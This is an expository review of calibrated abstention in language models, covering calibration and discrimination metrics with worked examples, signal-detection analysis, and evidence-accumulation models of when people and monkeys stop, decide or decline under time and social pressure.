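# Calibrated abstention in language models under limited compute, limited time and user pressure

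## What calibrated abstention is and how it is measured

A language model practises calibrated abstention when it declines the questions it would probably get wrong and answers the rest. This helps prevent confident false answers. The model needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right and a rule for deciding, from that estimate, whether to give it. Both may work well with ample compute and time but fail when either is short or when a user wants a definite answer.

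The Lisbon earthquake of 1 November 1755 fell on a Saturday, and a model that has not memorised this can work it out by counting through the calendar. Suppose someone asks the same model for the day of the week three times. The first time, the model has a few thousand tokens for reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one), so it does the count, checks it and answers "Saturday". The second time, it has only forty tokens and cannot finish the count, so it may reply that it cannot tell, or offer "probably Saturday, perhaps 60 percent". The third time, the limit is still forty tokens, but the user will accept only the name of a day, and the model wrongly answers "Sunday".

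A model can answer a question outright, hedge by giving an answer and stating how likely that answer is to be right, or abstain by giving no answer because any answer is too likely to be wrong.

The token limit is compute pressure. A deadline in seconds is time pressure, which is similar, but delays outside the model's own reasoning, such as a slow web search, can also use up the time. The user's demand is social pressure, which doesn't change how much evidence the model has about 1755.

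Ordinary tests would miss most of this. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, objected that evaluations of test-time scaling (giving a model more computation when it answers) assume that a system should always answer. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, a point that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) repeat from earlier work in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. On such a test, guessing "Sunday" never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better if the guess happens to be right.

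### Kinds of abstention

Researchers use the word "abstention" broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as refusing to answer a query and lists three grounds for it: nobody could answer the query as it stands, the model is not confident enough, or a reply would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy.

Safety refusals are a different behaviour. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well have a correct explanation available, and higher confidence would only make the refusal more important. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) therefore separates "epistemic abstention", which depends on confidence, from safety refusal, which depends on a policy, and argues that scoring them together would confound the two. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction,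 but it counts caveats as abstention, whereas the usage above would often class them as hedges.

Lack of knowledge also comes in two forms. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate questions that have no unique answer, because they are ambiguous or leave something out, from questions that have a unique answer the model cannot reach unaided. An example from Kirichenko and colleagues is of the first kind. A dog's owner quotes a prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Reasoning cannot supply the weight, so the model should ask for it. The Lisbon question is of the second kind, because the model could answer it with more reasoning or a calendar tool.

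Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, argues that a single confidence threshold conflates wrong answers to sound questions with answers to questions that should get no answer. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a question should be answered, because a model can be fluent and sure about a question with a false premise.

There is some disagreement about which kind of uncertainty calls for abstention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when the question is ambiguous, and using retrieval or further training when the model lacks knowledge. The advice for missing knowledge works only if retrieval is available. A model limited to forty tokens and without access to a calendar has to abstain or hedge on the Lisbon question as well.

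The distinction also affects who can label the test cases. A benchmark's designers can mark the dog question once as one that every model should abstain on, but the right label for the Lisbon question depends on the model. Ravikumar calls this dependence an open problem in benchmark design. A limited budget makes labeling harder, since the same model may be right to answer a question when it has four thousand tokens and right to abstain when it has forty.

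### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. One way to measure it is to multiply the probabilities the model gives to each token in the answer, usually with an adjustment for length. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence in words, or train a small classifier on its internal activity. These measures can disagree. Users normally see only the stated confidence, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it may be poorly calibrated even when the token probabilities are well calibrated, or the reverse.

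Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Formally, for every value *p*, answers given with confidence *p* should be right with probability *p*.

Here are ten answers from an imaginary model.

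| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Result | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

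$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

At confidence 0.9 the model gets three of four answers right, a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. At 0.8 it gets one of two right, a gap of 0.30, and at 0.6 one of four, a gap of 0.35. Weighting each gap by its share of the ten answers gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.26. The model is overconfident at all three confidence levels. The choice of bins matters because, in a single wide bin, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

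Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is on average. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win if you drew one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had the higher confidence. Ties count as half. The table has five right and five wrong answers, which make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in 7, so AUROC is 18.5 out of 25, or 0.74, compared with 0.5 for chance.

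In this table, the ten results stay the same and only the confidence changes. The last column is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 or 0.6, as above | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, in the same order | 0 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
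| 0.5 on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 on right answers, 0.99 on wrong ones | 0.495 | 1 | 0.49 |

The bottom row, which follows an example from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), has terrible calibration and perfect discrimination. The row above it is the reverse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that ECE alone can favour the less useful model, using a model of this kind that reports 90 percent confidence on every question and is right 90 percent of the time.

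Abstention suffers much more when confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones than when it is poorly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.995, the bottom model abstains perfectly, although a user who sees "99 percent" beside a wrong answer is badly misled. No threshold helps the model that reports 0.5 on everything. A developer can often repair calibration afterwards by rescaling the numbers, as in the second row, but this does not change AUROC because the numbers stay in the same order. The Brier score penalises both faults, so it is a fair summary but does not show which fault a model has.

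Developers seldom publish these measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They present the check as an illustration rather than a full survey.

### From confidence to a decision

A model that abstains needs an answering threshold, which should be set according to the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective accuracy, which Wen and colleagues list as "reliable accuracy", is the share of those answers that are right. The model in the first table answers four questions and gets three right at a threshold of 0.85, and answers six and gets four right at 0.70.

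Ravikumar warns that calibration figures computed only on answered questions are strictly comparable only when coverage is equal, because a model that answers only when confident will look better calibrated as a result. For example, among the ten answers, ECE is 0.15 for the four with confidence above 0.85, 0.20 for the six above 0.70, and 0.26 for all ten. If a user pressured the model into answering every question, its calibration would therefore look worse even if its confidence values stayed the same.

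Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a cleaner separation. Count a question as a case for answering if the model's answer would be right, and as a case for abstaining if it would be wrong. The hit rate *H* is the share of cases for answering in which the model answers. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of cases for abstaining in which it answers anyway. With *z* as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

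$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

The sensitivity *d'* measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart. The criterion *c* measures its general readiness to answer, and is positive when the model leans toward abstaining and negative when it leans toward answering. Both formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed in each kind of case, with equal spread.

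| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy | *H* | *F* | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| None | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | undefined | undefined |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 moves only the criterion, so selective accuracy falls while *d'* stays the same. The share of correct decisions, counting both right answers and well-placed abstentions, is seven in ten at either threshold, so it doesn't show the change. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem with benchmarks that report one accuracy for an agent's decision whether to act, because a model that fails to recognise the right moment can get the same score as one that recognises it but holds back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by pairing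 tasks that differ in a single detail, one calling for action and the other for restraint, and giving credit only when a model gets both right. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

In the bottom row of the table, the model answers everything, so both rates equal 1 and *z* is infinite. A standard correction, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies to refusals, adds 0.5 to the count of answers and 1 to the count of cases in each rate. Both rates become 5.5/6 and *d'* is zero, but the AUROC of the underlying confidence is still 0.74. A user's insistence that drives coverage to 100 percent can therefore make a model appear to have lost all ability to tell good answers from bad, and only a separate measurement of its confidence would show otherwise.

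Dong and colleagues note that on ordinary benchmarks *c* depends on the mix of examples, so a value from one benchmark does not apply to another. The sign of *c* also depends on which response a study counts as positive. The study of system prompts counts refusing as positive, so a positive *c* there means a reluctance to refuse.

### Where pressure can act

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models the decision to abstain as a comparison between confidence and a threshold. Something has to end the reasoning that produces the answer before that comparison takes place. Pressure could do harm by affecting the confidence, the threshold or the point at which reasoning ends, and every experiment on the subject needs to identify which of these it affects.

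Limited compute, limited time or user pressure could damage the confidence signal, so that the model gives wrong answers as much confidence as right ones and AUROC falls. These constraints could also move the threshold without changing the signal, as in the step from 0.85 to 0.70, which raises coverage, lowers selective accuracy and leaves AUROC unchanged. Or they could make the model stop gathering evidence too soon, as the forty-token limit does in the calendar count. The model's answers then get worse, and if its confidence fell to match, it would answer fewer questions.

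These failures need different remedies. If the threshold for answering has dropped, a developer can reset it, but no threshold will work if the confidence signal no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that has run out of evidence needs either a larger budget or permission to abstain. Experiments have to be designed to tell these failures apart, because they can occur together. For example, a user who demands an immediate reply may both lower the threshold and cut the reasoning short. To isolate the effect of the demand, an experimenter has to add it while holding the reasoning fixed, and record the model's confidence as well as its reply.

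## How models of evidence accumulation explain when people stop and decide

Statisticians and psychologists developed models of when to stop gathering evidence long before language models existed. These models describe a decision-maker, usually a person or a monkey choosing between two answers, who collects noisy evidence until a stopping rule is met. We can use them to calculate how accurate the decisions will be, how long they will take and how confident the decision-maker should be in each. They therefore provide a standard for how decisions should change when time is short.

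### The sequential probability ratio test

You have one of two coins that look alike, and you want to work out which one it is by tossing it. One lands heads 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. You could fix the number of tosses in advance and go with the majority, or you could keep a running score and stop once heads or tails is far enough ahead.

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently developed the second method, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). Let *p*₁(*y*) be the probability of an observation *y* if the first hypothesis is true, and *p*₂(*y*) its probability if the second is true. After *n* observations the running total is

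$$L_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_1(y_i)}{p_2(y_i)}$$

Each observation moves the total, *L*ₙ, up if it favours the first hypothesis and down if it favours the second. Sampling continues while the total stays between an upper and a lower bound, and the first bound it reaches determines the answer. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, *L*ₙ is also the logarithm of the current odds.

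With the coins, each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If you stop when heads or tails is six ahead, the odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, in favor of the side that is ahead. You will be right 92 percent of the time and need 25 tosses on average. If you chose the number of tosses in advance, you would need about 47 to be right equally often. Most of the extra tosses are wasted, because someone who has committed to 47 keeps going even after 15 heads in the first 17, when the remaining tosses are very unlikely to change the answer.

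Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that the SPRT needs the fewest observations on average among all methods with the same error rates, whether those methods fix the number of observations or let it vary (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006, *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*). A single run can still be long, and some runs with the coins will take more than 47 tosses.

The proof requires the observations to be independent and the decision-maker to know both probability distributions, and therefore how informative each observation is. In the coin example, you know that the bias is 60 to 40 but not which side it favors. Each observation also has to use the same amount of time or other resources, and no deadline may cut the test short. If any of these conditions fails, a fixed bound may no longer be the best rule.

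Sometimes the decision-maker does not control when the evidence ends. Bogacz and colleagues call this the interrogation paradigm, in contrast to free response. A 1933 result by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson implies that, if the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the most accurate choice is the one that the running total of evidence favours when the signal to answer comes. A language model that hits a token limit halfway through its reasoning is in much the same position.

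### The drift diffusion model

If the observations become smaller and more frequent, the running total turns from a series of jumps into a continuous, jittery path. Psychologists began using such random walks to explain human choices in the 1960s, and Roger Ratcliff's version of 1978, the drift diffusion model, became the standard one. In its simplest form,

$$dx = v\,dt + dW, \qquad x(0) = 0$$

Here *x* is the net evidence for one answer over the other. The drift *v* is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer arrives, so an easy question has a high drift. The term *dW* is random noise, scaled so that its variance grows by one unit per unit of time. The person decides when *x* reaches a bound at +*a* or −*a*.

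Someone with reason to expect one answer can start closer to its bound instead of at zero. If the drift *v* is known, the best starting point is the logarithm of the prior odds, divided by 2*v*. With *v* = 1, a person who is 73 percent sure of an answer before seeing any evidence should start at 0.5, halfway to a bound at 1.

Non-decision time is the part of the response time spent on things other than accumulating evidence, such as taking in the question and pressing a key. It makes responses slower without making them more accurate. The time spent on the slow web search in the earlier example is non-decision time.

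Accuracy follows from the odds. If the decision-maker knows the size of the drift, evidence of *x* gives log odds of 2*vx*. At the bound these are 2*va*, so

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2va}}$$

Mean decision time takes one more step. The noise averages out to zero, so on average the path has moved by *v* times the mean decision time when it stops. It stops at +*a* when the decision is right and at −*a* when it is wrong, so its average end point is also *a*(2*P* − 1), which works out as *a* tanh(*va*). Setting the two equal gives

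$$\text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(va)$$

These formulas describe the speed–accuracy trade-off. Lowering the bound makes decisions faster but less accurate, because the noise has less time to average out. The table shows the trade-off for *v* = 1. Its last two columns give the number of correct answers per unit of time when the next question comes 1 or 5 time units after each decision.

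| Bound *a* | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Right answers per unit time, gap of 1 | Right answers per unit time, gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.153 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.142 |

Halving the bound from 1 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points and cuts decision time by about 70 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how else the time could be used. When the gap between questions is short, the lowest bound gives the most correct answers in a given time because the next question arrives quickly. When the gap is long, hurrying saves only a small part of each cycle, and the middle bound gives more correct answers. Bogacz and colleagues proved that a single best bound exists for this measure and for several others, including some that give extra weight to accuracy. A sensible decision-maker may therefore accept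 lower accuracy under time pressure.

Accuracy can fall because a decision-maker has become less careful or because the evidence has become worse, and decision times help distinguish the two. Halving the drift while leaving the bound at 1 lowers accuracy to 73 percent, just as halving the bound does, but mean decision time rises to 0.92 instead of falling to 0.23. Bogacz and colleagues warn that an experimenter who tries to make a task harder may only lead people to change their bounds, which can be detected from response times.

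For the same average decision time, an outside cut-off reduces accuracy more than lowering the decision bound does. If someone interrupts the process at time *T*, accuracy is Φ(*v*√*T*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. With *v* = 1 and a cut-off at 0.76 units of time, accuracy is 81 percent, compared with 88 percent for someone who takes 0.76 units on average but chooses when to stop. Reaching 88 percent with a fixed cut-off takes 1.39 units. Someone who chooses when to stop can decide sooner when the evidence happens to be clear and take longer when it is mixed, which a uniform limit prevents.

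The model fits much of the observed behaviour. Response times in two-choice tasks have a long tail of slow responses, and so do the times at which a drifting path first reaches a bound. In monkeys that judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, certain neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in eye movements, fire faster as evidence builds up, and the animal responds when their firing reaches a fixed level. *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* provides more direct evidence, from a task that displays the running total as the position of a wandering pigeon. Three groups of 60 people watched the pigeon and pressed a key for left or right when they were ready, so its position showed how much evidence each person had at that moment. People stopped at a bound, as the models assume. They usually chose the side the pigeon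 was on, and the exceptions arose partly because it kept moving randomly during the unavoidable delay before the keypress.

The simplest version of the model predicts that right and wrong decisions take equally long on average, but people's errors are often slower than their right answers and sometimes faster. Researchers usually account for this by letting the model's parameters vary from trial to trial. Varying the drift makes errors slower, because they are concentrated on the hard trials, which also take longest. Varying the starting point makes errors faster, because they tend to happen when the path begins near the wrong bound and reaches it quickly.

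In a race model, each answer has a separate total, and the first to reach its bound wins. Bogacz and colleagues compared six models and showed that all but the race model reduce to drift diffusion with suitable parameters, and that these models perform best with those parameters. A race model is less efficient because it doesn't count evidence for one answer as evidence against the other.

### Confidence as a function of evidence and time

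This theory seems at first to explain confidence poorly. If every decision happens at the same bound, the decision-maker always has the same amount of evidence and should always be equally confident. This is true in the coin example, where a lead of six means odds of 11.4 to 1 whether it comes at the sixth toss or the sixtieth. But people's confidence varies a lot from one decision to the next. In *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024) describe this as the reason many researchers gave up drift diffusion for other models when they wanted to explain confidence.

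The difficulty goes away if the decision-maker doesn't know how hard the question is. Suppose that drift varies from question to question according to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance *s*². Its sign says which answer is right and its size says how easy the question is. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, derived what the decision-maker should then believe. By Bayes' rule, after evidence *x* at time *t*, the drift has a normal distribution with mean *x*/(*t* + 1/*s*²) and variance 1/(*t* + 1/*s*²). The probability that it is positive, and so that the positive answer is right, is

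$$P(\text{right} \mid x, t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{t + 1/s^2}}\right)$$

Time appears in the denominator, so the same evidence is worth less if it took longer to arrive. Slow evidence is a sign of a hard question, and on a hard question noise accounts for more of what has accumulated. With *s* = 1:

| Elapsed time *t* | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being right with evidence of 1 | 81% | 76% | 69% | 63% |
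| Evidence needed to be 76% sure | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.12 |

The second row shows that when difficulty varies, keeping confidence constant requires more and more evidence as time passes. A decision-maker who keeps the evidence bound at 1 therefore accepts lower and lower confidence, perhaps without noticing. "Fixed bound" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether evidence or confidence is fixed.

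The formula depends only on the current evidence *x* and the time, not on the path that led there. Drugowitsch and colleagues proved that it holds whatever bounds the decision-maker uses, because the bounds remove some of the paths that could have led to *x* but don't change what reaching *x* implies about the drift. The same paper shows that confidence calculated this way is calibrated at every decision time.

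A decision-maker is calibrated only if it correctly judges how difficulty varies. Evidence of 1 at time 0.25 justifies 81 percent confidence when *s* = 1, but only 69 percent when *s* = 0.5 and most questions are hard. Drugowitsch and colleagues also consider an observer who treats every question as average in difficulty. This observer is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even though the evidence is sound.

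Calder-Travis and colleagues compared several versions of the drift diffusion model with confidence reports from a new preregistered experiment. The versions that fit best treated confidence as accumulated evidence with a penalty for the time taken. People therefore seem to use roughly the right rule, although the penalty was not quite the right size for the task. They also keep accumulating evidence for a moment after they choose. This extra evidence tends to support right choices and undermine wrong ones, which helps explain why people are more confident when they are right.

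Calder-Travis and colleagues stress that decision time relates to confidence in opposite ways within a condition and between conditions. Among decisions made under the same instructions, slower ones should be less confident, because the evidence came in slowly. But when an experimenter asks people to be more careful, they move their bounds outward and become slower, more accurate and more confident. In the first table, raising the bound from 0.5 to 1 more than triples the decision time and increases accuracy from 73 to 88 percent. A correlation between thinking time and confidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the question or the instructions made people think longer.

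### Why bounds should sometimes fall

A deadline is the clearest reason to lower the bound during a decision. Suppose that in the coin example you must answer after a set number of tosses, and the penalty for each toss is a hundredth of the penalty for a wrong answer. If heads is one ahead with two tosses left, it is worth continuing, because two tails would reverse your answer. With one toss left, the same lead is enough to stop on, because a tail would only produce a tie and leave you guessing.

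Frazier and Yu (2008), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved that this result holds generally and extended it to deadlines that come at an uncertain time. In their model, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, *c* for each unit of time and *d* for missing the deadline. The best policy at each moment is to continue if the probability of the first hypothesis lies within a certain interval and to answer if it lies outside. They proved that this interval never widens over time, and that it shrinks to nothing if the deadline is certain to come eventually.

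The proof compares the expected loss from stopping with the expected loss from continuing. Waiting one step adds at least *c* to the loss and brings the deadline closer, so continuing becomes less attractive for any given belief. The proof requires that the chance of the deadline arriving at the next step, given that it hasn't arrived yet, never falls over time. Fixed, normal, gamma and exponential deadlines all satisfy this. A deadline that comes either very early or very late doesn't, because someone who has got past the early period has less reason to hurry.

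The penalty for missing the deadline must also be at least half the penalty for a wrong answer, because a blind guess is wrong half the time. If it is smaller, a person who is still undecided may prefer to decline to answer by letting the time run out, and the interval can widen as the deadline approaches.

Frazier and Yu also simulated coins that land heads 45 or 55 percent of the time. When the deadline became less predictable, the best decision bounds were closer together and began to narrow earlier, because the risk of missing the deadline was spread over more of the trial. Frazier and Yu predict that people with a poorer sense of time will answer earlier and less accurately under the same deadline.

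Mixed difficulty is a reason to lower the bound even when there is no deadline at all. Drugowitsch and colleagues worked this out by dynamic programming, which starts from the end of the decision and reasons backwards. Let *g* be the probability that the first answer is right, and let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The value of being in a given state is the best of three options:

$$V(g,t) = \max\bigl\{\,g,\;\; 1-g,\;\; \mathbb{E}[V(g', t+\delta)] - c(t)\,\delta\,\bigr\}$$

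At each moment, the decision-maker can give either of the two answers or gather evidence for another short time δ, which incurs a penalty at the rate *c*(*t*) and yields an updated belief *g*′. If every question is equally hard and the penalty rate is constant, the best policy is to answer once confidence reaches a fixed level, as in Wald's test. If difficulty varies between questions, the required confidence falls towards 50 percent over time, even when the penalty rate is constant.

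The formulas above show why. If a decision-maker with *s* = 1 has no net evidence after 8 units of time, the drift is probably smaller than a third in either direction. At a drift of one third, getting from even odds to 73 percent accuracy takes 2.08 units of time on average, nine times as long as at a drift of 1. A person who is still undecided after a long time has probably met a hard question, and thinking about it longer improves accuracy little. It's then better to guess and move on, or to decline where the rules allow it.

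The bound should fall faster when questions are generally harder, when the penalty for each extra second grows during the decision, and when the next question follows soon after the current one, because time spent on a hopeless question then delays more rewarding ones.

### Urgency, and what people actually do

Neuroscientists describe a similar effect called urgency. An urgency signal is neural activity that rises with elapsed time, regardless of the evidence. If it pushes the activity for both answers towards a fixed threshold, each answer needs less evidence to reach it, which has the same effect as a falling bound. The review *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* describes recordings from area LIP in which activity started higher and this signal rose more steeply when the animals were under pressure to be fast. Speed pressure therefore seems to lower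 the bound at the start and make it fall faster.

Drugowitsch and colleagues predicted that urgency should be the same for easy and hard trials, because a decision-maker who doesn't know a trial's difficulty can rely only on their current belief and the time elapsed. The LIP recordings they examined support this prediction.

The urgency-gating model goes further and largely abandons accumulation. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* explains that evidence in this model leaks away within about a quarter of a second, so the decision rests mostly on the latest evidence. A growing urgency signal multiplies that evidence until it reaches a threshold. With a falling bound, by contrast, the decision-maker keeps all the evidence but needs less of it to decide as time passes.

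It is less clear whether people's bounds really fall. Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted models with time-varying bounds to data from two monkeys and six people who judged the direction of moving dots. They then inferred what penalty for time would make the observed behaviour optimal. This penalty stayed fairly constant at first and then rose, from about 400 milliseconds in one monkey and 650 in the other, and more gently in the people. The method assumes that the subjects behaved optimally, so the result doesn't show that they did. Time-varying bounds fitted all eight subjects better than fixed bounds, even after a correction for the extra parameters. But the fixed-bound model had only three parameters, and its drift varied between trials only with the strength of the motion.

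That comparison was a little unfair, because varying drift and falling bounds both explain why slow answers are so often wrong. *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015) tested both accounts more broadly, with data from humans and other primates in three kinds of task. Fixed bounds explained the data better overall, but the result varied with the task and with procedural details such as how much practice the subjects had. The study concludes that earlier research had underestimated how hard it is to tell the two accounts apart. This suggests that many people keep a fixed bound even where in theory they should lower it. But the bound is on the amount of evidence, so if the questions vary in difficulty, the confidence behind slower answers still falls.

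Most of this work also concerns choices between two options. With more than two, the best decision boundaries are curved, and *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* shows that a curved boundary can look like urgency even though it stays fixed over time.

The case for falling bounds is stronger when there is a real deadline. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* cites two experiments with deadlines. Thura and colleagues found that people answered with less and less confidence as the deadline approached. Murphy and colleagues found that a drift diffusion model with falling bounds described well how people judged moving dots under a deadline.

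## What time limits and other people do to human decisions to hold back

Most of the experiments described so far required an answer on every trial, so they could not measure abstention. In the few that let subjects decline, time limits had opposite effects. Monkeys declined more often when they had less time to look, while shoppers facing a hard choice declined less often when hurried. Both results are possible if a time limit can affect either the evidence or the amount of evidence that the decision-maker demands.

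### A small reward for declining

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, trained two monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. The dots were visible for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds, and the share moving together ranged from none to about half. After a delay, the monkey looked at one of two targets to report the direction. A right answer earned a drink, and a wrong one led to a short time-out with no drink. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Looking at this target always earned a drink, about 80 percent as large as the one for a right answer.

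While the dots were moving, the monkey didn't know whether the safe option would be available, so it had to judge the motion on every trial. Ignoring the time-out, it would have earned the most liquid by taking the safe option whenever its chance of being right was below about 80 percent.

Over 150,558 trials, the monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. They could have done this by learning that weak or brief motion tends to lead to errors, without judging how good their evidence was on each trial. But they were right more often when they turned down the sure reward than when it wasn't offered, at almost every motion strength and duration. If they had gone only by the difficulty of the display, their accuracy on equally difficult displays would have been the same in both cases. The improvement also appeared when Kiani and Shadlen replayed identical sequences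 of dots, so the monkeys must have been responding to variation in their own evidence.

Kiani and Shadlen explained the behaviour with a bounded accumulation model in which the monkey declines if the log odds of being right, given the accumulated evidence and the time elapsed, fall below a fixed criterion. They estimated the model's three free parameters from how often the monkeys declined and how accurate they were when they had no option to decline. The model then predicted the monkeys' accuracy when they had the option but chose to answer (*R*² = 0.95). A single confidence threshold therefore accounts for the behaviour at every viewing time. The monkeys declined more often when the evidence was cut short, as expected with a constant threshold.

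The same experiment included recordings from 70 neurons in area LIP, where activity rises as evidence builds up. If their firing stayed at an intermediate level before the third target appeared, the monkey was more likely to take the sure reward later. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that shortly before the monkey reports its choice, LIP neurons also carry information about whether that choice is right. Choice and confidence seem to draw on the same accumulated evidence, so distorting that evidence would probably affect both.

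### Elapsed time lowers confidence

Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, asked six people to judge similar displays and answer whenever they were ready. People gave their answer and their confidence with a single eye movement. They looked at one of two bars to choose a direction, and where they looked along the bar showed how confident they were, from a guess to certainty. For a given strength of motion, people were less confident when they took longer to answer. This was also true among wrong answers.

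Slow answers might be those where the evidence happened to be poor. To separate time from evidence, Kiani and colleagues played the preceding frames backwards for 160 milliseconds on some trials with very weak or no coherent motion. This roughly cancelled the evidence that had just come in, so people had to gather it again. The five participants answered about 223 milliseconds later on average. Their accuracy didn't detectably change, but their confidence fell by about as much as the extra time would predict.

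The cancellation was imperfect because noise in the brain keeps accumulating while the frames run backwards, and there are signs of a small loss of accuracy in the data. But Kiani and colleagues found that in four of the five people, confidence fell by more than the change in accuracy would explain.

The reversed frames left people less confident than their accuracy warranted, because they treated a slow decision as a sign of a hard question. Treating slowness this way is usually sensible, as the confidence formula in the previous section implies. But someone who declined to answer whenever their confidence fell below a fixed level would have declined more often after the reversed frames, with little or no gain in accuracy.

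### Putting off a choice

Outside the laboratory, people often avoid choosing by postponing the decision. A person who cannot choose between an action film and a documentary may turn the television off. Psychologists call this choice deferral. It differs from abstention as used here because there is no correct choice of film. The person may be unsure what they want, or may hope for a better option later.

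Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*, represent deferral by adding a time limit to an accumulation model. Preference for each option builds up as the person thinks about its features. If preference for one option reaches the bound before the time limit, the person chooses it; otherwise, the person defers. Anything that slows the build-up therefore makes deferral more likely. This explains why people defer more when the options are equally attractive or when none of them is very good, and less when one is better than another in every respect.

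Bhatia and Mullett describe two other models of deferral. In one, deferral is an extra option that competes with the rest, and in the other, people defer if the options aren't attractive enough. Their own model predicts more specifically how deferral relates to decision time, and they confirmed this prediction by having the same people choose both with and without the option to defer. Penn Today's *People More Likely to Defer Making Decisions the Longer They Wait* reports that people in the experiment who had not chosen after about 3.5 seconds probably wouldn't choose at all.

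In a simple drift diffusion model with a time limit, hurrying can either raise or lower deferral. Suppose there is a right answer, the drift is 1, and a person who has reached neither bound by the limit declines to answer.

| Bound | Time limit | Questions answered | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 41% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 91% | 73% |

Halving the time limit without changing the bound makes the person answer far fewer questions, but their answers are right just as often. If the person also halves the bound, they answer more questions than they did under the original time limit, and more of the answers are wrong.

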